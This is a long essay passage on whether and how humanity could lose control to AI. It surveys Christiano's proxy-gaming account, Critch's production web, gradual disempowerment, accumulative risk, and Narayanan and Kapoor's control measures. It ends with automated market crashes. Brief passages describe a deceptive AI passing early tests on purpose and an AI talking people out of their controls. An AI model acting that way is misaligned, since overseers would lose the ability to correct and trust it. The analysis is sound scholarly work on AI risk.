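In September 2026 Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. An earlier experiment, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, tested Claude's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

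It is harder to tell how much faster this makes the research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe research was twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then examined about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the difference.

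The two findings do not contradict each other. METR compared one year with the next, and a company's computing power and staff can also grow in that time. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR's estimate is also harder to check than usual because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

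In a November 2026 interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps people build its successors, a major factor behind his lab's growing capabilities (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

On these figures, PASTA does not exist yet. People still led about three quarters of Anthropic's AI research in August. AI research is also only one field, where researchers do much of their work on computers and often get results quickly. An AI that had automated all of it would still have to learn to run a chemistry laboratory or build a factory. But the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months makes it hard to dismiss Karnofsky's loop as remote.

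### Does generality come back in?

Critics can object that technological autonomy and social acumen are not narrow. To outperform the world's scientists and engineers combined, an AI would have to read, reason, choose questions, design experiments, manage projects and weigh evidence in every field. To persuade nations to give up their resources, it would have to understand law, economics, military power and the people in charge. An AI with either ability would probably count as AGI by the Singapore standard of "most" cognitive work.

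Karnofsky's own account supports the critics. Besides the specialised systems, he describes AIs that gain "generic human abilities", such as brainstorming and learning from textbooks, and then learn science much as a person would. AI development has so far followed this second route. Claude, for example, now leads a quarter of its maker's AI research, but it also answers legal questions and drafts letters.

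Dividing the work among many specialised systems does not fully answer the objection. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. If a collection of systems can count as AGI, one that automates all of science is a strong candidate. Karnofsky's claim that PASTA may be "narrower" would then be doubtful for the collection as a whole, even though it would be true of the individual systems.

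The best reply is that an AI's abilities can be broad and still fall short of AGI. Strict definitions of AGI require it to match people at almost all cognitive tasks, and an AI could run most of science while remaining bad at nursing, comedy or repairing an old house. Humanity might therefore lose control before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. A defender can add that the loss of control could begin with an AI skilled only at AI research. But if that AI used its skill to acquire the other abilities, it would be much more general by the time it threatened anyone. The reply is therefore a reason to think that AGI is unnecessary, but not that a narrow system would be enough.

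Even this reply is difficult to test in the case of social acumen. Critch and Krueger's historical example is the Holocaust, which they describe as precipitated in large part by one person's highly influential language at a time of geopolitical unrest. His language was powerful, but he was a human being with general intelligence who also commanded a party, a police force and an army. Other countries eventually defeated him, so the example does not satisfy the unstoppability clause either. A program that ranks news stories can influence millions of readers without understanding politics, but getting their governments to surrender control would take much more than changing what they read.

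Of the three abilities, only replication speed is truly narrow. A self-copying machine would only need to spread faster than people could respond, which would not require it to understand science or people. No existing machine can do this with physical resources, and designing the first one would probably take very broad engineering ability, whether people or AI systems did the work.

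## The view that competition and dependence erode control gradually

People may also give up control gradually because each step benefits them. A firm lets software choose its suppliers because its rivals have done so and cut their costs. A ministry lets software draft its regulations because it can't hire enough lawyers. Each decision may be sensible, and no machine has to deceive anyone or spread faster than people can respond. Years later, the firm and the ministry may be unable to do this work without the software, like the hospital whose staff had forgotten how to build a rota by hand.

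If this view is right, it explains why people might not stop a system they knew was doing harm, which is where the argument for strategic agents is weakest. Whoever stops first can lose out to competitors, and people can depend on the system so much that stopping would be too disruptive even if everyone stopped together.

### Getting what one can measure

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether his choice will lead to the kind of society he wants, so the person helping him has to understand what they are doing and why it should help.

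Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people could try. Organisations will train AI on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they care about. For a while, the proxy and the real goal improve together. A police force that has to reduce complaints may begin by preventing crime, but eventually it may do better on the measure by suppressing complaints, hiding its failures and giving citizens a false sense of security. Companies that maximise profit may similarly end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

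People can respond by choosing a better measure or banning particular abuses, and Christiano thinks this will work at first. But as the economy becomes more complex, the problems become too hard for people to fix by reasoning. They then use AI to make the repairs, training it by trial and error on another measure. Meanwhile, many people really are getting richer, so experts can disagree in good faith about whether anything has gone wrong. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Eventually, large-scale reform faces the combined opposition of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

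Christiano later explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) why turning back would be hard. He imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Only the second obstacle requires AI systems that act strategically against people.

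Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that organisations with crude goals would outcompete others. In the discussion of his essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), he argued that a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano replied that long-term survival and earnings are also easy to measure, and that firms already use them to guide decisions. Both points are fair for firms. Wiener's bottle factory would have gone bankrupt, which would have stopped it. A police force that suppresses complaints faces no such check, so the argument that control erodes gradually is stronger for public bodies than for companies.

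Ngo also asked why people couldn't keep improving AI and replace the bad systems later. Christiano answered that change might be too fast, with serious investment in the problem starting only five to ten years before the most rapid progress. He added that the slow decline might well end abruptly, unless people were too disorganised to fight back. This concession is important because it means strategic resistance may still settle the outcome.

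### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story, summarized below, in which competition causes most of the harm.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Companies build management software on it, and managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so almost every industry automates its decisions. Some companies replace even their chief executives.
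3. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another ever faster. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside input, and most of them retire their human workers on generous terms.
4. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the paper trail. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, nobody can persuade a court that the companies are doing harm.
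5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. When people finally agree that the companies must stop, they depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down.
6. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

At the fourth step, people lose the ability to see what the companies do, and at the fifth, they lose the ability to withdraw them. The early steps are the most familiar. Amazon, for example, has already automated much of its purchasing.

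Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The ending is the same each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, a social process that produces the same result whichever person or machine fills each role. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who is in front.

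In the story, competition keeps the process going by driving out slow producers. Shutting down one company or repairing one AI system therefore achieves little, because a rival takes its place. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure and giving companies better ways to cooperate, as well as working on individual systems.

The concept is useful, but the stories are weak evidence that real events would converge in this way, because Critch wrote all the versions and gave them the same ending. He also acknowledges that industries have sometimes competed to be safer.

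### Would a firm with aligned AI act against its owners?

Christiano was not convinced by the production web. He asked at what point a company would act against its shareholders' interests if every company ran on AI that faithfully served them. He argued that competition forces companies to produce efficiently but doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. An aligned AI chief executive could compete as hard as any other and then spend the profits as the shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work to secure them. It would also warn the board about where the economy was heading, since the outcome would be bad for the shareholders too. Christiano suspected that Critch had assumed misaligned AI without admitting it.

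Critch replied that the board itself would gradually give up its influence, even if the AI always followed its instructions. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly and adjusts to its wishes. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law discourages competitors from making one.

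He also objected to treating alignment as something that a system either has or lacks. If each step preserves 99.99 per cent of what people want, about 37 per cent is left after 10,000 steps and practically nothing after a million. This calculation assumes that errors accumulate uncorrected. A nearly aligned system might help people find its remaining faults, but Critch doubted that this would work unless the system was already very close to what people wanted.

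The two men also disagreed about how much it costs to keep people involved. Christiano thought the cost was tiny, and Critch agreed that it was tiny in the long run. But supporting people and letting them supervise have different costs. Suppose one automated firm reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while a rival of the same size gives 1 per cent of its return to people and grows by 9.9 per cent. After a century, the first firm is only about 10 per cent larger. If another rival waits for human approval of its main decisions and grows by only 5 per cent a year, the first firm is ten times as large after 50 years.

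These growth rates are invented, but they show how both men could be partly right. Competition might leave people with plenty of money while making it very expensive for them to supervise anything. Christiano's objection refutes the claim that competition alone would make aligned companies destroy their owners, but it is weaker against the claim that the owners would end up with little say. The owners would need an agreement with their rivals to keep their say, and Christiano himself thought it important to study the treaties that people, or AI acting for them, might negotiate.

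### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content even when nobody demands it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need, which they think is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

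The economy is the clearest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and payment for labour has made up around 60 per cent for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, which they mostly earn by working. If AI did the work, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to cater to them. Strikes would lose their force once employers could replace the strikers with AI. People and firms would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, so there could be less human skill to fall back on before AI was ready to do the work.

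States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that treats its people badly enough risks a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. A state that taxed AI profits and used automated police would need its citizens even less.

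Ideologies have spread through people, so one that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them. AI that writes, recommends and consumes material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early example of a pattern that spreads through machines. "Sydney" was a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations with it went viral, reports about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so the example shows only that such a pattern can pass from one model to another.

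The state can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these same connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both law and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government replaces lost wages with regular payments, people keep their income but come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. Companies, governments and individuals all have similar reasons to choose AI when it is cheaper or better, so human influence may decline everywhere at once.

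Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over events. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get even basic necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, since growth, crime figures and public services might all improve. Owning shares might not protect people from it. As an example, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

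Institutions sometimes go on serving people they don't need, so the history is more mixed than Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so perhaps citizens can win rights only from a state that needs them, but can keep those rights once it no longer does. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that working people pay for pensions and expect to draw them one day. There has not yet been a country where hardly anyone works. Their claim that the loss of control would be effectively irreversible also needs separate evidence.

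### Many smaller harms

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that may run smoothly while people lose their influence over it, whereas the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is more concerned with a society that breaks down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" account of catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly destroys or permanently cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative account, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

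| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each doing local damage |
| **Spread** | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Along particular connections between institutions |
| **Final stage** | Rapid escalation with nothing to slow it | A triggering event hits a society that has lost its resilience |

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust official information, and errors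 in the AI systems that support hospitals and communications worsen the crisis. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

An accumulative catastrophe could happen even if each AI system remained under its owner's control. During the blackout, operators might still be able to switch off every system involved, but this would not restore electricity or people's trust in one another. People would have lost control in the sense that they could no longer respond together.

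The obvious objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also shows that connected societies can recover, since the same connections carried research, medical supplies and vaccines. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how much damage a society can absorb before it can no longer recover, and she calls for simulations and monitoring to find warning signs. Without such an estimate, the accumulative hypothesis describes a possible route to catastrophe but doesn't show how likely it is.

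### How general the machines would have to be

Christiano's account is mainly about AI with a detailed understanding of the world, as he confirmed in a discussion with Ngo. Ngo had first read it as an account of narrow systems, which is an easy mistake because a simple program can pursue a simple measure. Christiano said he had not meant to limit it to narrow systems. He compared Facebook's news feed to a toaster. The feed may increase political polarisation as a side effect, but engineers who improve the feed are not making it better at polarising people.

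AI would need much less ability to bring about the early part of Christiano's account. For example, a police force can discourage people from reporting crimes without using a computer. Generality matters later, when people can no longer understand the economy well enough to repair it and reform meets organised opposition. AI that could bring about this later stage would probably meet Carlsmith's condition of strategic awareness.

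Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process doesn't require AI either, since companies competed long before AI existed. The production web, however, requires software that can manage staff, resolve conflicts, negotiate and write code. Its companies eventually run mines, factories and power supplies without human help. No single program has to do all of this, but the web as a whole would be about as capable as a human economy.

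Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will outcompete people in "almost all societal functions", including decision-making, art and companionship. Such machines would, at least collectively, come close to meeting the usual definition of AGI. Kulveit and colleagues differ from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how people lose control, and less about how capable AI must be before the loss is complete. Their account requires neither a sudden jump in ability nor a machine that seeks power. People's influence could start to shrink much earlier, because a government needs its workers less as the share of its revenue from AI profits grows.

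Kasirzadeh assumes the least about AI's abilities. Faked videos, hacked devices, surveillance and automated trading can each come from a separate system with limited abilities. Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that the argument also holds for narrower AI, provided it has extreme and uncontrollable abilities in particular domains. The 2040 scenario still includes more capable AI, such as AI that takes over its own maintenance and development. Without such AI, far fewer people would lose their jobs, and a permanent collapse would be harder to believe. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore the best candidate for explaining how a catastrophe could happen before AGI, but if the AI is less capable, more of the damage must come from other causes, such as war and crime.

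### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He says they include feedback that reinforces a change but leave out feedback that slows or reverses it, as when job losses lead to strikes, which lead to new laws. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers attacked threshing machines. He adds that many workers threatened by AI today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way, because countries differ in their laws and institutions.

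Taken literally, Jedlička's claim about feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, Christiano expects popular movements for reform, and in one of Critch's versions people ask their governments to shut the production web down. All of these writers include resistance, but in their accounts it always fails. The better form of Jedlička's objection is that they don't show why resistance should fail every time.

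The best reply comes from Kulveit and colleagues' main argument. People who resist usually have power because somebody needs them. A strike hurts an employer by stopping production, and a revolution may succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. AI could replace both the strikers and the soldiers, and it could help a government detect protests before they grow. If one country limited AI alone, its people might keep their influence, but it might fall behind countries that did not. The most powerful economies could then be the ones whose citizens had the least say.

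Jedlička's own examples partly support this reply. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, even though employers still needed workers at the time. He also cites the 2023 campaign by American screenwriters. Their strike won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios could not yet make films and series without writers.

People are therefore in the best position to resist early, when institutions still need them but the harm is small and disputed. By the time the harm is obvious, they may have little bargaining power. Jedlička's answer is that people may react to the expected effects of AI strongly enough to change its course before those effects occur, which he calls the "social singularity". Hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and union bargaining are early signs of this, though he accepts that current protests are too small to stop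 the spread of AI. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, the protesters might face the automated police that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

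## The view that people and institutions remain in control

Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to hand important decisions to AI once it makes them better or more cheaply than people do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect organisations to be much slower and more careful. The two computer scientists accept that AI may transform society as electricity did, and that its abilities will probably keep growing. But they think the transformation will take decades and that people can stay in control throughout, without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They leave out military AI, so their argument doesn't cover Wiener's machine for launching nuclear weapons.

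### Why better models change society slowly

A new AI method has little effect on society until somebody turns it into a product, people start using it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor call these steps invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Narayanan uses software as an example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, and AI code editors are the innovation. Early adopters use the editors to make simple apps, and a later stage might bring extreme personalisation.

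The last step, reorganizing work around a new technology, can take the longest. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had hardly affected productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Progress is slower still where mistakes can cause harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, since losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they need it on real roads. Developers could expand the trials only as fast as was safe, which took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably, which they think has also held back AI agents.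 The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a later paper, co-written by both men, that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

### Control without alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could keep a superintelligence from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit how much power AI gets in the first place. A brilliant program that can only draft letters has much less power than a mediocre one that can send payments.

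They don't think alignment can do this job alone. If someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. They are also sceptical of having a person approve every decision, because that person either becomes a rubber stamp or makes the firm slower than a less careful rival. Critch would agree about the rival. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that engineers already have many methods between these extremes:

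- auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards;
- monitoring software can alert a person when a system behaves unexpectedly;
- circuit breakers can stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit;
- access rules can restrict a system to the data and tools its task requires;
- designers can make actions reversible, so that people can undo mistakes.

Most of these methods come from older fields such as safety engineering and cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that supervising AI will become a growing part of people's work, much as factory workers now monitor machines that do work once done by hand. If so, institutions will still need people, and the main cause of gradual disempowerment will be absent. Farrell and Shalizi take a similar position on government in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), denying that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

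Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes orders too literally, but a poor one to Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a deceptive system would pass the early tests on purpose. They call deception an engineering problem and rely on examining the system's internal workings and on several layers of defence. But even a leading AI company can get ordinary engineering wrong, as Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests showed.

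Their optimism about control depends partly on a prediction they made in April 2025. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks, and that trained people are already close to the limit. If they are wrong about persuasion, an AI system might talk people out of using the controls they have.

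### What the adoption figures measure

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but most of them may ignore it or use it only for trivial tasks. Recent adoption figures range from about 25 per cent to almost 90 per cent, depending on what researchers counted.

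The consultancy McKinsey has the highest figure. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and an organisation counts as a user even if only its marketing department uses AI. Benaich also cites Ramp, a payments company, which found that 55.9 per cent of the businesses in its sample paid for AI in September 2026. Ramp's figure doesn't measure how much those businesses used it.

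The US Census Bureau asks a much wider range of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025, the question covered only the production of goods and services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, so later figures are not comparable. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 40.7 per cent (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

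Much of companies' use of AI may be light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

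The figures support the claim that AI changes organisations more slowly than it spreads. But adoption is not slow in every sense, since the Census figure rose by about two fifths in eleven months. The figures are also weak evidence of caution where errors could do serious harm. Health care and social assistance businesses reported slightly more AI use than average, 27.6 per cent against 24.6. A plausible explanation, given in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, is that many doctors use AI for low-risk tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. But the Census figures don't distinguish a clinic that transcribes notes from one that lets AI choose treatments.

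None of these surveys measures control, because they don't count the decisions that people have handed over or record whether anyone can reverse them. Robodebt would not have appeared in the Census Bureau's figures even if it had been American, because the Bureau surveys businesses and Robodebt was a government program. Few officials would have described its method, dividing annual income by twenty-six, as AI.

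### What changed by November 2026

Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They criticise many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who they say take AI's potential seriously but ignore whatever might slow its effects. They also criticise people who understand those obstacles well but want to preserve existing professions and institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would ask how to make the trials faster, whereas a technological optimist might ignore the trials and a defender of the status quo might only point out the delay.

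They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They have also become more interested in recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 guide, they explained that they had barely discussed it in the original essay because obstacles outside AI, such as regulation and the habits of organisations, would remain however well AI redesigned itself. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself. By November 2026, measuring progress towards self-improvement was the first item on the new organisation's research agenda.

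They still deny that success on tasks with easily checked answers shows that AI can do open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. AI's successes in mathematics fit this distinction, because a computer can check a proof. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's AI research is harder to reconcile with it, although the company's estimate doesn't show how much of that work was open-ended.

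Kapoor and colleagues want society's defences to centre on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep working, which they call the most neglected part of those defences. They emphasise resilience because they expect powerful models to be widely available, and a developer that makes its own model safe can't stop people from using somebody else's. The earlier guide adds that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities, so a society that prepares only for the harms it foresees will miss many of the important ones.

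Narayanan and Kapoor share Kasirzadeh's concern with resilience, and the 2025 essay acknowledges the similarity. However, they worry less about attackers and more about companies and governments that use AI in their own interests. They expect such use to cause serious harm but probably not an existential catastrophe.

### Who could have stopped it?

On this view, the people who choose to automate are responsible when automation goes wrong. Officials adopted the formula behind Robodebt and the MiDAS software, through which Michigan wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud. Their agencies expected to recover money, and someone in government could have ended either scheme. People who hold this view see the failures as political and think that blaming a loss of control to machines gives the officials an excuse.

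This view is right about blame. Robodebt's averaging formula had no aims, and a minister shouldn't be able to blame it for the government's decisions. But a government can be responsible for a system that the people subject to it can't control. Although the government could have stopped Robodebt, the public could not, at least in the years before outsiders could force a change.

Narayanan and Kapoor list governments, model developers, application developers, deploying organisations and end users as levels of control, and they generally want control to sit as far down this list as possible. But the list leaves out the people a system makes decisions about. The end user of a benefits program is the caseworker, not the claimant. A claimant can appeal to the government, but in these cases the government was running the system.

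Slow adoption of advanced AI doesn't protect the people whom automated systems make decisions about. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list of about 50 tools that predict how individuals will behave so that organisations can make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice and child protection. Most of the tools use statistical techniques that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign of caution, because simple methods are easier to understand and check. But it also means that crude systems already make or shape important decisions, and people can lose control of those decisions before more advanced AI is adopted. Organisations also don't always test these systems carefully before using them. Many hospitals were already using a program from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers found that it missed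 two thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, helped by regulation, to be the main reason people stay in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Self-driving cars are evidence for this view. Cruise, which expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo. But a crash is easy to trace to the car, and it does the company serious harm. They concede that it went differently with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on them more, and regulators were slow to act. The incentive to fix mistakes can be even weaker with a debt-collection system, because an agency that overcharges people may gain from its errors until a court makes it repay them.

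Even an operator that wants to stop a system may notice the harm too late, or lack the staff to do the work without it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in the few tasks that require superhuman reactions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the system as a whole. Financial markets also automate the fast parts, but there the machines trade against one another.

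## Can people step in fast enough? Evidence from automated markets

Financial markets are a good place to test Wiener's warning that a machine may do damage before anyone understands what it is doing. Investors have followed automatic rules for decades, and exchanges keep detailed records of trades, so investigators can reconstruct some crashes second by second. The programs in the best-documented cases were also narrow. None had a model of the people who ran it or could resist being switched off.

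### Rules that sold because prices had fallen

In the 1980s many American pension funds adopted a strategy called portfolio insurance, although nobody promised to pay for their losses. A computer model calculated how much of its money a fund should keep in shares at each level of the market. The fund sold shares when prices fell and bought them when prices rose. Funds that expected to be able to sell quickly felt safe holding more shares.

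This can work for one fund, because somebody else will usually buy what it sells. By October 1987, however, funds with $60 billion to $90 billion in shares were using the strategy, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). Under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20 per cent of its shares if the market fell by 10 per cent. The market fell by about 10 per cent between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, after bad trade figures and a proposal to end tax breaks for takeovers. Even on the lowest estimate, the funds should by then have sold $12 billion of shares under their models, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one fund's adviser told it to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

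The sales fed on each other in five steps.

1. Share prices fell, so the models told funds to hold fewer shares.
2. Most funds sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares.
3. The selling pushed the price of futures below the price of the shares themselves.
4. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the cheap futures and sold shares.
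5. Share prices fell further, so the models required more sales.

Other investors could see that the funds would have to sell, and sold before them. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. Users of portfolio insurance sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, and three of them sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. The task force found that these sales were only a small fraction of what the models required.

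The funds could have stopped following their models. One institution stopped selling at about 2 p.m. on Monday, after selling 13 batches of shares worth almost $100 million each. But a fund that stopped while the others continued was left holding shares that were losing value. Some mutual funds, which weren't using a model, also sold heavily because customers wanted their money back, and their selling had much the same effect on the market. The crash therefore looks more like Critch's agent-agnostic process than like a case of owners losing control of a machine.

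How much the models contributed to the crash is disputed. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, doubted that a spiral of this kind explained it. They argued that the spiral theory described at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, which resulted from the general fall (CFTC, 1988). Shares had been expensive by historical standards, and markets in Tokyo and London fell too, so prices would probably have dropped even without portfolio insurance. The sales figures are weaker evidence that the models caused the fall than that they made it faster and deeper.

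On Tuesday the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in index futures at 12:15, partly because of a rumour that the New York Stock Exchange was about to close. The Dow rose by 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after one o'clock, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt had kept most of the funds out of the market, but it hadn't changed the output of their models. Prices recovered later that afternoon, when large companies announced share buybacks.

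### The crash of 6 May 2010

In 2010 American share prices crashed and mostly recovered within 36 minutes. The country's futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated the crash together. Their report, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), centres on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled investors all day. By half past two, the value of offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

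A mutual fund company then decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It could have asked a person to manage the sale or used a program that took account of the price. Instead, it chose a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

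| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
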